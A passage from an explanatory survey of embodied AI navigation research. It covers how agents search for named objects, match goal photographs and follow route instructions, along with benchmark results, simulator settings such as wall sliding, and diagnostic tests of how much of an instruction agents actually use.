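| Searcher | Peeks | Turns on the spot to look around | Beelines | Exhaustive searches | Time in the target's room |
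|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent imitating shortest paths | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.1% | 20.5% |
| Agent imitating people | 19.6% | 4.3% | 10.3% | 55.3% | 22.4% |
| Agent trained by reinforcement learning | 9.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 49.0% | 27.7% |
| People | 13.8% | 5.1% | 23.6% | 52.1% | not reported |

All three agents received the object's category as their goal, so these differences come from how they were trained. The comparison between the two imitating agents is the best controlled because they share a network design. The agent trained by reinforcement learning also had a different design and different training objectives.

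Later work disagrees about whether shortest paths can teach an agent to search. In *SPOC*, Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues (2023) trained an agent only on shortest paths and found that it explored and backtracked in new houses. *HM3D-OVON* (2024) found instead that agents learned better from routes that include exploration. It suggests that the difference may be due to its more complex houses or to less useful exploration routes in the earlier comparison. In a simple house, the shortest path may already pass most of the places where an agent would have to look.

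*PIRLNav* (2023) trained agents first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Agents that started from human demonstrations ended up better than those that started from shortest paths or automatic exploration, even when the researchers matched their success rates on the training houses before reinforcement learning. *IntentNav* (2026) uses human routes to teach an image-and-text model to choose destinations instead of individual movements. It looks ahead in each demonstration to find which frontier, or edge of the explored area, the person was heading for, and trains the model to choose that one.

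### Expectations about rooms

People looking for a toilet skip the kitchen because they know what kitchens usually contain. An agent given only the word "toilet" has to learn this in training or get it from a model that already encodes knowledge about houses. *Learning Object-conditioned Exploration using Distributed Soft Actor Critic* (2020) describes an agent, trained by reinforcement learning, that peeked into rooms and seemed to use its surroundings, such as a kitchen, to decide where to look. These observations come from individual runs, so they can't show how often such expectations helped.

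The *Habitat-Web* measurements give little support for the idea that the agent learns strong expectations about where objects are found. The agent that imitated people spent about as much of its time in the target's room as the one that imitated shortest paths (22.4% against 20.5%), even though it was far more successful. Time in the right room is an ambiguous measure, because an agent that fails to notice the object also stays there longer. Ramrakhya and colleagues also replaced 10,000 of 50,000 demonstrations with searches for randomly placed objects, where knowing about rooms doesn't help. Success went from 32.4% to 33.2%, so practice in searching thoroughly helped at least as much as the ordinary demonstrations it replaced.

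A thorough search can find most targets without any learned expectation of where they are. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?*, tested a simple rule that sends the robot towards randomly chosen corners of its map until an object detector finds the target. The rule succeeded in 83.8% of attempts, compared with 84.4% for a policy that had learned where to go next and 98% for people. Under a tight time limit, proportional to the length of the shortest route, the rule scored 69.5% and the learned policy 69.6%.

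The object's name barely affects how this rule explores and matters only once the detector reports a match. Better recognition made more difference than learned exploration. Replacing a general-purpose detector with one tuned to similar houses raised the rule's success rate from 77.7% to 83.8%. Wang and colleagues examined 120 failures by hand and attributed 68 to detection errors, most often a bed mistaken for a sofa, and only 15 to running out of time to explore.

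Engineers can also build in expectations about rooms directly. Scicluna, Paul and Alempijevic (2026), in *Room-Mediated Co-occurrence for Zero-Shot Object-Centric Semantic Navigation via Frontier Scoring*, used a pretrained image-and-text model to estimate how strongly each object's name is associated with nine types of room. The score for a visible object o and a target t is

score(o, t) = Σᵣ pₒ(r) · pₜ(r)

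where pₒ(r) and pₜ(r) are the estimated probabilities that each belongs in room type r. If a stove is 80% kitchen and 20% dining room, and a microwave is 90% and 10%, their score is 0.74. A robot looking for a microwave would then favour frontiers near the stove.

This system found its target in 53.9% of attempts, against 52.3% for a system that matches the whole camera view to the target's name. The second system can also favour a view of a kitchen when looking for a microwave, so the small gain doesn't show that expectations are useless. The room estimates also correlated poorly with where objects actually occurred together (rank correlation about 0.33). *PIRLNav*, which learned from 77,000 human demonstrations, succeeded more often (64.1%) but took less direct routes.

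The robot in *Hierarchical Fast-Slow ReAct Agent for Zero-Shot Object-Goal Navigation* (Lan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reached 68.75% on the same kind of houses without training on the task. It normally heads for the frontier whose view best matches the target's name. When every frontier is far away, it consults an image-and-text model, which can read a record of the rooms and objects seen so far. Deleting that record lowered that figure by 3.35 percentage points. But 2.55 of those points came from attempts that ended because the robot had no frontiers left, so the record may have helped mostly by keeping the search going. Consulting the model at every choice of frontier was slightly worse than never consulting it about frontiers (64.8% against 65.35%).

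Language models seem to predict which room an object belongs in better than where in the room it will be. Miura (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation*, asked two models to generate furnished rooms and compared them with real ones. The models chose objects that suited the type of room, but the objects' positions did not vary between room types as they do in reality. Miura then used the generated positions to decide where in a real room to look first. With Qwen3.5-27B, the better of the two models, this reduced the area searched by 3.6% to 7.7% of the room compared with searching without expectations about position. Using the positions of objects in real rooms reduced it by at least three times as much.

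## Goal images and learning to match two views

An agent can get the direction of its goal from coordinates, or the kind of object to look for from a name. When the goal is a photograph of some spot in a house, the agent has to work out the direction by comparing the photograph with its current view. If both images show the same bookcase, but it is larger and further to the left in the photograph, the photographer was probably closer to it than the agent is, and either standing or facing further to the right.

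Computer vision researchers call this sub-task relative pose estimation. The answer is a translation t, which is the distance and direction from one camera to the other, and a rotation R, which is the difference in the directions they face. The agent can find these by matching only if the two images show part of the same scene, so it may have to explore first.

In the standard version of the task, the photograph comes from a random spot in the building, and the agent succeeds if it stops within a metre of that spot. The photograph may show little more than a wall and a door frame, so knowing about sofas and kitchens may not help. In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) asked whether navigation reward alone can teach an agent to match the photograph with its current view, or whether the agent needs separate training first.

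### Three ways to combine the images

Monaci and colleagues trained agents that shared a basic design but processed the two images differently. The agents had the same actions as the blind agent and a reward of the same form. They trained for 500 million steps in 72 scanned buildings and were tested in 14 others. All of them received the photograph at every step, so "reward alone" here means only that there was no pretraining.

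With late fusion, the agent processes each image separately and combines only the results. The smaller networks reduce each image of 112 by 112 pixels, or 37,632 colour values, to 128 numbers before comparing the two. By then the network may have lost the details needed to match the corner of a shelf in one image to the same corner in the other.

Channel stacking combines the images at the start. A colour image has three channels (red, green and blue), so stacking the photograph on the current view makes a single image with six. The network's filters then process the same part of both images together, which helps if the shelf is in roughly the same position in both. If the shelf is at opposite edges, only the network's later layers, which cover more of the image, can connect the two views.

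Cross-attention here divides each image into 49 patches and compares every patch of the current view with every patch of the photograph. The shelf can therefore be anywhere in either image, but the network has to learn which of the 2,401 possible pairs are worth attending to.

The agent receives the same pixels in each case, so the goal information doesn't change. *FGPrompt* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that the arrangement of those pixels can greatly affect how often the agent succeeds. After 50 million training steps, a network that stacked the two images succeeded in 78.9% of attempts and a late-fusion network in 13.0%. Placing the images side by side in one wide picture gave 54.8%. Stacking them along a separate axis, so that the filters also had to slide from one image to the other, gave 20.5%.

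### Pretraining on pairs of views

With longer training, the stacked network reached 90.4% and a larger version reached 92.3%, both without pretraining. This was surprising because Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues (2024) had found reward too weak a signal to train their cross-attention network, DEBiT, in *End-to-End (Instance)-Image Goal Navigation through Correspondence as an Emergent Phenomenon*. They therefore taught DEBiT to match views before it learned to navigate.

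The first stage uses cross-view completion, a task from *CroCo* (2022). The network receives two images of the same scene from different positions, with part of one hidden, and has to fill in the hidden part. To do this well, it needs to find the corresponding part of the other image. Bono and colleagues used 1.8 million such pairs.

In the second stage, the network learns to predict the relative pose and the visibility v, which is the share of the photograph's patches that are visible in the current view. The training data were about 68.8 million image pairs from routes through simulated buildings. The network learns to minimize

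L = Σ [ |v − v\*| + 1(v\* > τ) · ( |t − t\*| + |R − R\*| ) ]

where the asterisks mark true values and the sum runs over image pairs. The factor 1(v\* > τ) equals 1 if the visibility exceeds the threshold τ, which was 20%, and 0 otherwise. The network is therefore not penalized for failing to locate a place it can't see. Visibility is also useful for navigation, because a low value suggests exploring further and a high value suggests approaching.

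Bono and colleagues then kept this network fixed while the rest of the agent learned to navigate from reward. After 100 million steps, the agent succeeded in 81.2% of attempts, compared with 6.8% when the whole network learned from reward alone. With only cross-view completion it succeeded in 65.7%, and with only pose training in 23.6%. Learning to match views thus helped more than learning from correct poses, and it also made the pose training more effective. With both stages, 92.5% of the network's pose estimates were within 1 metre and 10 degrees of the truth, compared with 39.7% without cross-view completion.

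The pretrained network had also learned which parts of the two images correspond, although neither stage trained it directly to do this. In selected image pairs, the patches with the strongest cross-attention between them showed matching parts of the scene, but Bono and colleagues did not measure how often this happened. The agent apparently uses more than the pose, because a version that received only the predicted pose and visibility, instead of the network's full output, reached just 20% success even in training.

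Pose training did not improve late fusion, which scored 8.0% with it and 10.1% without it. So the training helped only when the network could compare the images in detail.

### Sliding along walls

Monaci and colleagues traced much of the disagreement between these results to a setting called sliding in Habitat, the simulator both groups used. When it is on, an agent that walks into a wall at an angle glides along it. Otherwise, the agent stops and often has to turn before it can move again.

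*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) had identified this setting as a problem for agents that receive coordinates. The researchers built a virtual copy of a real laboratory and tested nine navigation models in both. Some agents had learned to take shortcuts by sliding around obstacles, which a real robot can't do because it stops on contact. With the simulator's settings from a 2019 competition, the correlation between success rates in simulation and reality was 0.18. It rose to 0.844 after the researchers turned sliding off and adjusted other settings.

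Sliding is on by default. Monaci and colleagues examined the code of six navigation projects and found that five, including DEBiT, turned it off. Only the project by Sun and colleagues left it on. Monaci's team therefore trained and tested every network in both settings.

| How the network combines the images | Pretrained | Success with sliding | Success without sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion | No | 12.5% | 13.2% |
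| Channel stacking, as in Sun and colleagues | No | 83.6% | 31.7% |
| Channel stacking, simpler version | No | 83.2% | 44.6% |
| Channel stacking in a vision transformer | No | 71.1% | 35.3% |
| Cross-attention (DEBiT) | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cross-attention (DEBiT) | Yes | 90.5% | 81.7% |

Turning sliding off roughly halved the success rate of every stacked network, or worse, but cost the pretrained network only 8.8 percentage points. (In one summary line, Monaci and colleagues call sliding the realistic setting. This is a slip, since they say elsewhere that robots stop at obstacles, and their tables show the reward-trained networks falling far behind when sliding is off.)

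The fall from 83.6% to 31.7% is the largest in the table. The simpler stacked network fell to 44.6%, and it differs only in lacking a step that rearranges blocks of neighbouring pixels into extra layers. The details of the network therefore affect the size of the effect but not its direction.

The pretrained network's advantage may also have more than one source. DEBiT is much larger than the small stacked networks and has a second visual network for finding free space. It needed pretraining, since the same design scored zero without it. But Monaci and colleagues did not give a stacked network the same pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining gap is due to cross-attention.

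### Carrying skills over from the easier setting

An agent that can't slide has a harder task, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean it learned less. To check whether it had, Monaci and colleagues turned sliding off and tested the stacked agent that had trained with it. This agent succeeded in 54.6% of attempts, compared with 31.7% for the agent that had trained without sliding from the start. Another 100 million training steps with sliding off raised the first agent's success rate to 65.7%.

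The agent lost 29 percentage points when it could no longer slide, so it had relied on sliding. But it had also learned something generally useful that the other agent had not. Monaci and colleagues tried to locate this by copying only part of the agent and training the rest from scratch without sliding.

Copying the visual network and training it further gave a success rate of 38.5%, while copying it and keeping it fixed gave 26.4%. Copying only the memory and decision-making parts gave 6.1% at best. Those parts may still have learned something useful, because a new visual network has to learn to produce signals they can already use, which may be very hard to do from reward. Copying everything worked much better than copying the visual network alone, so the agent seems to have improved at both seeing and acting.

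The same test on DEBiT gave a different result. Its pretrained matching network stayed fixed, so sliding could affect only the rest of the agent. The version trained with sliding scored 59.5% when sliding was turned off and 79.6% after further training, slightly below the 81.7% of the version trained without it. Practice with sliding therefore seems to help mainly when the agent still has to learn to match images.

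### How much pose information the agents learned

Monaci and colleagues also tested whether navigation reward had taught the agents to estimate relative pose. They froze the weights of each visual network and trained a probe to predict the pose and visibility from its output. Each probe had about 3 million parameters and learned from labelled image pairs like those used to pretrain DEBiT.

For the stacked network trained with sliding, the probe predicted 41.6% of poses to within 2 metres and 20 degrees, compared with 31.9% for the same design trained without sliding. When the researchers copied the sliding agent's visual network and trained it further without sliding, the figure stayed at about 41%. DEBiT reached 96.8%, but its pretraining had included pose estimation.

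They conclude that navigation success and pose information go together. The simpler stacked network doesn't fit this pattern, which makes the evidence weaker than it sounds. With sliding, it succeeded in 83.2% of attempts, against 13.8% for the late-fusion network of the same type, yet the probes' accuracy was nearly the same (29.3% and 26.0%). An agent may be able to navigate fairly well without the full pose, by using a rough sense of direction or checking whether its view is becoming more like the photograph.

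The probes show that agents can learn some pose information from navigation reward, without pose labels. The researchers did not intervene on this information to test whether the agents use it to navigate.

### Why getting stuck could weaken vision

Sliding affects how an agent moves, but it also affects how well the agent compares images. Monaci and colleagues suggest that this is because sliding changes what the agent experiences in training. They confirmed that without sliding, an untrained agent keeps getting stuck against walls. It therefore rarely completes the last few metres of a route, where its current view overlaps with the goal photograph, and gets little practice at matching the two.

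The agents' failures fit this explanation. In 994 test attempts without sliding, the agent trained without sliding mostly failed by stopping too early, more than a metre from the goal, as one would expect if it couldn't tell whether it had arrived. The agent trained with sliding mostly failed by running out of time, usually because it got stuck far from the goal.

However, poor matching is unlikely to be the whole problem. The copied visual network contained as much pose information as the original, but the agent that used it still succeeded in only 38.5% of attempts. Getting stuck must also have limited what the agent learned about moving, as Monaci and colleagues acknowledge. They did not measure how often each agent saw the goal during training. Starting some training attempts close to the goal, with sliding off, would be a more direct test because it would give the agent practice at matching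 without making movement easier.

Nascivera, Geles and Scaramuzza (2026) met a similar problem when training a drone in *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation*. They found that collisions hindered training, so they turned off collision detection while the policy learned to imitate an expert, then turned it back on for the final stage of reinforcement learning. The finished policy reached the pictured viewpoint in 82.3% of 1,000 simulated flights and in 84% of 25 real ones. But it had also learned to estimate relative pose beforehand, and its starting view always overlapped with the photograph, so it depended much less on chance to see its goal.

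The sliding experiments separate the effect of training experience from the other two causes. Whether or not the agent can slide, the photograph contains the same information and the network receives it in the same form. Only the agent's experience differs, and this changes how well it learns to use the goal.

### Photographs of a particular object

A random view is an unusual way to tell a robot where to go. Krantz, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation*, point out that such a view may show a featureless wall, and that earlier versions of the task assumed the photograph came from the robot's own camera. They proposed using photographs of a particular object, such as the user's bed, taken with any camera. In their task, the camera's height ranges from 0.8 to 1.5 metres and its field of view from 60 to 120 degrees.

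To succeed, the agent now has to reach the object in the goal image, from any side, rather than the place where the image was taken. If the image shows a bed, stopping at a different bed counts as a failure.

Matching is harder for stacked networks when the goal photograph comes from a different camera, because the same object no longer appears at a similar size and height in both images. Sun and colleagues compared their stacked network with a second design, which uses detailed features of the photograph to adjust how the network processes the current view. With matching cameras, the stacked network scored 90.4% and the second design 90.7%. When the researchers varied the height, tilt and field of view of the goal camera, the scores fell to 64.6% and 70.2%. On photographs of particular objects, which also require longer searches, the scores were 3.4% and 9.9%.

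But the photograph now shows a recognizable object, which gives the agent another kind of clue. In *Navigating to Objects Specified by Images*, Krantz, Gervet and colleagues (2023) built a system from existing components, and its separate steps are easy to see. The robot explores the nearest frontier until enough distinctive points in its view match points in the photograph. An object detector then outlines the object in the photograph, so the robot heads for the matched points on the object and ignores those on the background.

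This system succeeded in 56.1% of attempts, compared with 8.3% for an agent trained from scratch by reinforcement learning. Its success rate fell to 52.3% when it used the centre of the photograph instead of the detector's outline, so recognizing the object helped a little. A version that waited for a match and then went to the nearest object of the same category succeeded in 48.8% of attempts.

The researchers also tried a version that replaced point matching with a comparison of whole-image summaries from one of two pretrained networks. After finding a match, the robot went to the nearest object of the right category. Success fell from 48.8% to 13.8% with one network and 9.7% with the other, because the robot usually ran out of time before finding a match. These networks can recognize a bed, but their summaries didn't reliably identify the same bed from a different angle.

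Even when it matched points, the robot often failed. The researchers examined 100 failed attempts. In 41, the robot had seen the object without recognizing it, and in 23 it had reported a false match, often because the background matched. Poor exploration accounted for only 13.

DEBiT later did slightly better than this system, scoring 61.1% without an explicit step for matching points. Its fixed network had learned from pairs of images taken with identical cameras, so it was unusable on this task until Bono and colleagues added small trainable layers to it.

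More recent systems also use both kinds of clue. *Think before Go* (2026) stacks the photograph and the current view to compare their layout, and uses a separate pretrained network to compare their content. *AnyImageNav* (2026) estimates how relevant each view is to the photograph. Once a view scores highly enough, the system matches the geometry of the two images to calculate where the photograph was taken and which way the camera faced.

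## How much of a route instruction an agent uses

Coordinates, names and photographs specify where an agent should finish. A sentence can also describe the way there, as in "leave the bedroom, turn right, pass the stairs and stop by the sink". Researchers call the task of following such instructions vision-and-language navigation. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017) introduced it along with Room-to-Room (R2R), a dataset of 21,567 instructions, averaging 29 words each, for routes through 90 scanned buildings. In the original version of the task, the agent moves between fixed viewpoints and succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the end of the route.

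A route instruction contains far more information than a destination's name, including turns, landmarks and their order. But an agent may be able to reach the destination without using most of this information.

### Scoring the route as well as the destination

Suppose the instruction sends a robot from the bedroom through the kitchen to the living room, a walk of 10 metres, when a door directly between the bedroom and the living room allows a 5-metre route. Either route counts as a success, but SPL compares the robot's path with the shortest one, so the robot scores 1 if it takes the door and 0.5 if it follows the instruction.

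In *Stay on the Path*, Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues (2019) objected that scores based on reaching the goal leave the role of language unclear. They proposed coverage weighted by length score (CLS), which multiplies a score for how well the agent's path covers the described route by a score for having the right length. Another measure, normalized dynamic time warping (nDTW), matches the agent's path to the described route point by point, in order. Its variant sDTW gives failed attempts a score of zero.

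In R2R, following the instructions never conflicts with taking the most efficient route, because every described route is the shortest one. The routes also take only four to six moves. *Room-Across-Room* (2020) warns that agents could do well on such routes while mostly ignoring the language. Its dataset, RxR, has longer and less direct routes. Yu, Deng and colleagues (2020) found that R2R's shortest paths also bias the actions agents learn.

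### Agents without instructions or without sight

Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, measured how well an agent could do with some inputs missing. They replaced the images, the instruction or both with zeros and trained a separate agent for each case. Every agent still received its previous action and the possible moves as input.

They also compared two training methods. With teacher forcing, the agent moves along the correct route during training, whatever it predicts. With student forcing, it follows its own predictions and learns the correct action at each place it reaches. The table gives success rates on R2R.

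| Inputs | Teacher forcing, familiar buildings | Teacher forcing, new buildings | Student forcing, familiar buildings | Student forcing, new buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and instruction | 27.1% | 19.6% | 38.6% | 21.8% |
| Images only | 21.2% | 16.6% | 30.6% | 13.3% |
| Instruction only | 23.0% | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| Neither | 18.5% | 17.1% | 4.1% | 3.2% |

With teacher forcing, the agent without images did better in new buildings than the agent with both images and instructions. Even the agent with neither input slightly outperformed a rule that picks a random direction and walks up to five steps (16.3%). The routes are regular enough for an agent to learn habits such as not turning left immediately after turning right. With student forcing, the agent with both inputs was clearly the best, so images can help. But in familiar buildings, an agent without instructions achieved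 about four-fifths of the success rate of the agent with both inputs.

Because each agent trained separately, these results show how far a shortcut can take an agent, not whether the full agent uses it.

Zhang, Tan and Bansal (2020), in *Diagnosing the Environment Bias in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, studied why agents do better in familiar buildings. Their agent succeeded in 56.1% of attempts there and 47.5% in new ones. Without images, it succeeded in 38.5% and 41.0%, so it had not simply memorized how the viewpoints connect. Differences in wording didn't explain the gap either, because the agent still did better in familiar buildings when the test instructions in both kinds of building were equally similar to the training instructions.

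The agent did worse in new buildings mainly because it relied on fine visual detail. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the usual image features with features describing the kinds of things in view, the agent succeeded 52.6% of the time in familiar buildings and 53.3% in new ones. The original agent had apparently learned what particular places looked like, which helps only in buildings it has already seen.

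### Masking objects and directions

In *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2021) altered the instructions given to trained agents without changing the agents. In one test they masked every noun, so "go left down the hallway" lost the word "hallway". In another they masked direction words such as "left", "forward" and "stop". Since any masking removes information, they also masked the same number of random words for comparison.

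Removing the nouns from RxR instructions reduced the HAMT agent's successes by 32%, compared with 23% for removing random words instead. Removing the direction words reduced them by 28%, compared with 9% for removing random words in their place. Nouns are about two and a half times as common as direction words in these instructions, so each direction word seems to matter more than each noun. On R2R, removing the nouns, and with them every landmark, reduced the PREVALENT agent's successes by only 20%. It still succeeded in about 46% of attempts.

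An outdoor agent, ARC, relied even more on directions, losing 90% of its successes without them. Masking nouns reduced its successes by 36%, while masking the same number of random words, which could include directions, reduced them by 55%.

The type of route also seems to matter. Without direction words, EnvDrop lost 23% of its successes on R2R, while an agent with the same structure but a different image network lost 39% on RxR. Random masking reduced their successes by similar amounts (11% and 14%). Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents need directions more on indirect routes. These results support the idea that route instructions can make an agent attend to language, although RxR's instructions are also nearly four times as long.

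The researchers then hid objects in the images instead of the text. Hiding the objects mentioned in the instruction reduced HAMT's successes by 23%, while hiding random objects reduced them by 20%. If the agent were reliably matching "sofa" to the sofa in view, the difference should have been larger.

### Changing one skill at a time

A success rate combines many decisions, and one early mistake can ruin the rest of the route. Yang, Majumdar and Lee therefore tested single decisions in *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents* (2023). The RxR dataset records which part of the route each part of the instruction describes, so they could cut the route and the instruction at the same point and add a new sentence to the instruction.

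For example, the instruction "Leave the bedroom and walk down the hallway, then enter the kitchen" might become "Leave the bedroom and walk down the hallway. Turn right and walk forward." The researchers moved HAMT along the first part of the route, ignoring its own choices, and recorded the probability it gave to each possible next move. They then repeated the test without the added sentence. The two runs were otherwise identical, so any change in the probabilities came from that sentence.

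HAMT responded strongly to instructions about stopping. Its probability of stopping was 65% when the instruction simply ended and 72% when a sentence such as "This is your destination" followed. The probability was about 36 percentage points lower when the instruction included the next step of the route.

To test direction instructions, Yang and colleagues used only places with an opening in the named direction and at least two openings elsewhere. An instruction to go left raised the probability of moving left by 38 percentage points, and an instruction to go right raised the probability of moving right by 44 points. Instructions to go forward or backward raised the probability of moving in the named direction by only 16 points each. The agent gave some probability to moving forward whatever the instruction, probably because 34% of moves in the training routes change the heading by less than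 15 degrees.

HAMT responded much less to landmarks. When a chair was in view and within 3 metres, the instruction "Walk towards the chair" raised the probability of moving towards it by only 6.9 percentage points. The agent's errors looked much like those of a rule that prefers to go forward. Naming a neighbouring room shifted the agent's expected move about a quarter of a metre towards it, too little to bring the agent closer on average. Naming a room several moves away had little or no effect.

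HAMT barely responds to a named object, yet it lost a third of its successes when nouns were masked. Small effects could add up over a long route, and masking a noun also disrupts the sentence around it. HAMT was better than the older EnvDrop mainly at turning. It gave correct turns an average probability of 44%, against EnvDrop's 27%. For moving towards objects, the figures were 12% and 11%.

### Recent agents at a fork

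Success rates have risen since these studies. The agent that Thomason and colleagues tested reached 22% in new R2R buildings. *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents VLN-AIEP, which reaches 77% in new R2R buildings, close to its 81% in familiar ones. On RxR, it reaches 74.5% in new buildings and 85.9% in familiar ones. Its sDTW of 62.9% in new RxR buildings means that its successful paths had an average nDTW of about 0.84 out of 1, so they mostly followed the described route.

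Agents can also use the instruction but lose their place in it. Huang and colleagues show an earlier agent turning left a second time because it compared its route with the whole instruction, including steps it had already completed. VLN-AIEP reduces the influence of completed steps, which raised the success rate from 74.2% to 76.4% with the rest of the system unchanged.

*NavBind* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested which words determine an agent's next move. It compared four agents built on large pretrained models in 3,252 situations, drawn from pairs of routes that share a stretch and then separate. At the fork, each agent received the instruction for the stretch it had already travelled, followed by the rest of the instruction for one branch or the other. Its position, view and history were the same in both cases, so only the remaining words indicated which way to go.

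The researchers compared the agent's first four actions under the two instructions. They also measured how much more probable a branch's correct actions became when the instruction matched that branch. If the average gain in log probability is d, the probability of each part of the correct action sequence typically rises by a factor of eᵈ.

| Agent | Success on whole RxR routes | Same actions under both instructions | Matching instruction favoured the correct actions for both branches | Factor eᵈ |
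|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 56.1% | 85.8% | 29.2% | 1.01 |
| StreamVLN | 54.4% | 32.4% | 80.4% | 2.31 |
| JanusVLN | 51.4% | 30.8% | 72.9% | 1.44 |
| FutureNav | 54.5% | 25.5% | 70.6% | 1.55 |

Uni-NaVid had the highest success rate but almost never changed its actions to suit the instruction. Chance would give about 25% in the fourth column, assuming the two branches are independent. Uni-NaVid might respond to the instruction after the four actions tested, but the correct actions for the two branches always differed within those four.

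StreamVLN used the instruction much more, though it still showed signs of habit. It repeated the same actions at 26.7% of forks between left and right and 37.2% of forks between forward and left. In training buildings, it gave the correct actions about 14% higher probability with original instructions than with recombined ones, compared with about 6% in new buildings. The awkward wording of some recombined instructions doesn't explain why the gap was larger in training buildings, so the agent had probably memorized some combinations of instruction and route.

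### Reversed turns and missing routes

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Navigator Remember?*, made a smaller change. In 82 R2R instructions, they reversed the first "left" or "right" where the agent could go either way. AwareVLN, which was trained on navigation data, took the original direction in 91.5% of attempts with the original word and 54.9% with the reversed one. CA-Nav, which uses a language model only to split the instruction into steps, took the original direction about equally often with the original word (64.6%) and the reversed one (67.1%).

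The agent that Peng and colleagues built from general-purpose models, without navigation training, obeyed the reversed word in 70.7% of attempts. But its overall success rate at reaching destinations on R2R routes was only 26.3%, compared with 64.7% for AwareVLN.

An agent that disobeys the reversed word may still be using language, because the rest of the instruction describes the original route. If the instruction is to turn left into the kitchen but the kitchen is visibly on the right, the agent has a reason to go right. The fork test avoids this problem by replacing all the remaining words.

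In a second test, Peng's team kept only the last phrase of each of 174 instructions, and AwareVLN's success rate fell from 62.4% to 35.3%. The route description helped, but the agent still succeeded more than half as often without it. R2R's short, direct routes probably contributed, since an agent looking for the final landmark will often follow the described path.

Agents also have trouble with conditional instructions. *If, Then, Otherwise* (Lee and P., 2026) tested four agents, including NaVid and NaVILA, on instructions whose correct branch depends on what the agent sees. The agents could move plausibly through the building and still take the branch the scene ruled out.

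Route instructions can therefore make an agent attend to language, as three of the four agents at the forks did, but they don't guarantee it. Uni-NaVid received the same instructions as the others and used them far less. Its training data may have let it do well without them, as in the kitchen where every demonstration ended at the blue mug. The same may be true of robot arms that still perform their tasks with the instruction removed. The fork test can't confirm this explanation, because the four agents also differ in design.

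### Instructions that name absent objects

A user may also ask for something that isn't there, such as a plate in the kitchen when the plate is in the lounge. In *VLN-NF*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would report this. They took instructions that name an object in a particular room and had a language model replace that object with a plausible one that was absent. An object detector then checked every view of the room for the new object, and a manual check of 5% of the pairs found errors in fewer than 2%.

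The test in new buildings contains 718 pairs of original and altered instructions. The agent has to reach the room, search it and report whether the object is there. To discourage guessing, Su and colleagues score each attempt by

S_room · S_report · C · min(p/ℓ, ℓ/p)

S_room is 1 if the agent reaches the room, S_report is 1 if it reports correctly, and each is 0 otherwise. C is the share of the room's objects that the agent saw, p is the length of its search, and ℓ is the length of a reference search. An agent that reports correctly after seeing 80% of the objects, on a search half as long as the reference, scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

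DUET, a trained navigation agent with an added "not found" option, reached the room in 53.8% of attempts and also reported correctly in 33.8%. Its average score was only 4.2%. An agent using Gemini 2.0 Flash reached the room in 39.4% and also reported correctly in 22.0%. ROAM, the researchers' system, uses a trained navigator to reach the room and a language model to search it. With GPT-4o, it reached the room in 62.6% of attempts and also reported correctly in 41.4%.

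Once in the right room, DUET reported correctly about 63% of the time, the Gemini agent 56% and ROAM 66%. An agent that always gave the same answer would be right about half the time. These language models were already old when the benchmark appeared in April 2026, so newer ones may do better.

Ordinary navigation training gives an agent no reason to check whether an object exists, because every instruction can be carried out. Adding a "not found" option doesn't solve this, since an agent that imitates example searches may learn to give up too soon. Poor searching explains only some wrong reports, however. When ROAM with GPT-3.5 wrongly reported that an object was missing, it had failed to reach the right room in 55.7% of cases, but had reached it in the rest.

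## One navigation agent given names, descriptions and pictures

Most of the agents described so far received only one kind of goal. A household robot needs to accept several, because its user can't photograph every object in advance and the word "plate" doesn't identify a particular plate. *GOAT-Bench* (Khanna, Ramrakhya and colleagues, 2024) placed agents in unfamiliar scanned houses and gave them 5 to 10 goals in turn, each of which was a category name, a description of a particular object or an image of one. An agent had 500 actions to stop within a metre of each object, and it started each search where the last one ended.

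### Three designs for the same task

The modular system has separate parts for mapping, recognition and movement. It builds a map and stores views of every object it detects. For an image goal, it matches distinctive points in the image to points in the stored views. For a description, it compares the text with the stored views using CLIP, a pretrained model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers so that a picture and its caption get similar lists. The robot explores until a stored view matches the goal.

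The chain consists of three policies, each trained by reinforcement learning on one format, and a planner that switches between them. The policies encode their goals with different pretrained networks: CLIP for names, BERT (a language model trained only on text) for descriptions, and CroCo v2 (trained to match views) for images. The chain's memory resets with every new goal.

The third design uses a single network for all goal formats. CLIP encodes every goal, so the word "oven" and a picture of an oven should reach the policy in a similar form. The network's recurrent memory carries over from one goal to the next. Khanna's team expected this memory to record the layout of the house, partly because the blind agent's memory had done so.

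The table gives results for goals of all formats together, in new houses but with familiar categories of object.

| Design | Memory kept between goals | Success rate | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular system | Map and stored views | 26.3% | 17.5 |
| Chain of three policies | None | 29.2% | 12.8 |
| Single network | Recurrent memory | 16.8% | 9.4 |

The ranking changes with the format. On names, the modular system succeeded in 29.4% of attempts, the chain in 25.8% and the single network in 25.7%. On descriptions, the modular system beat the chain by about five percentage points. On images, the chain beat the modular system by about fifteen, which is why it has the highest success rate overall. Since the formats are equally common, the single network's overall score implies that it averaged only about 12% on descriptions and images.

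Khanna and colleagues also tested the chain's policies separately, each on its own format. With familiar categories, the name policy succeeded in 32.5% of attempts, the description policy in 17.1% and the image policy in 48.2%. On the hardest set of unfamiliar categories, the rates were 15.7%, 13.5% and 45.3%. The name policy's success rate fell by about half, much more than the image policy's. This fits the difference between the two formats, because an agent must have learned what a word refers to in order to use it, but can match a picture of an object without having learned a word for it.

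### Memory, pretraining and ambiguity

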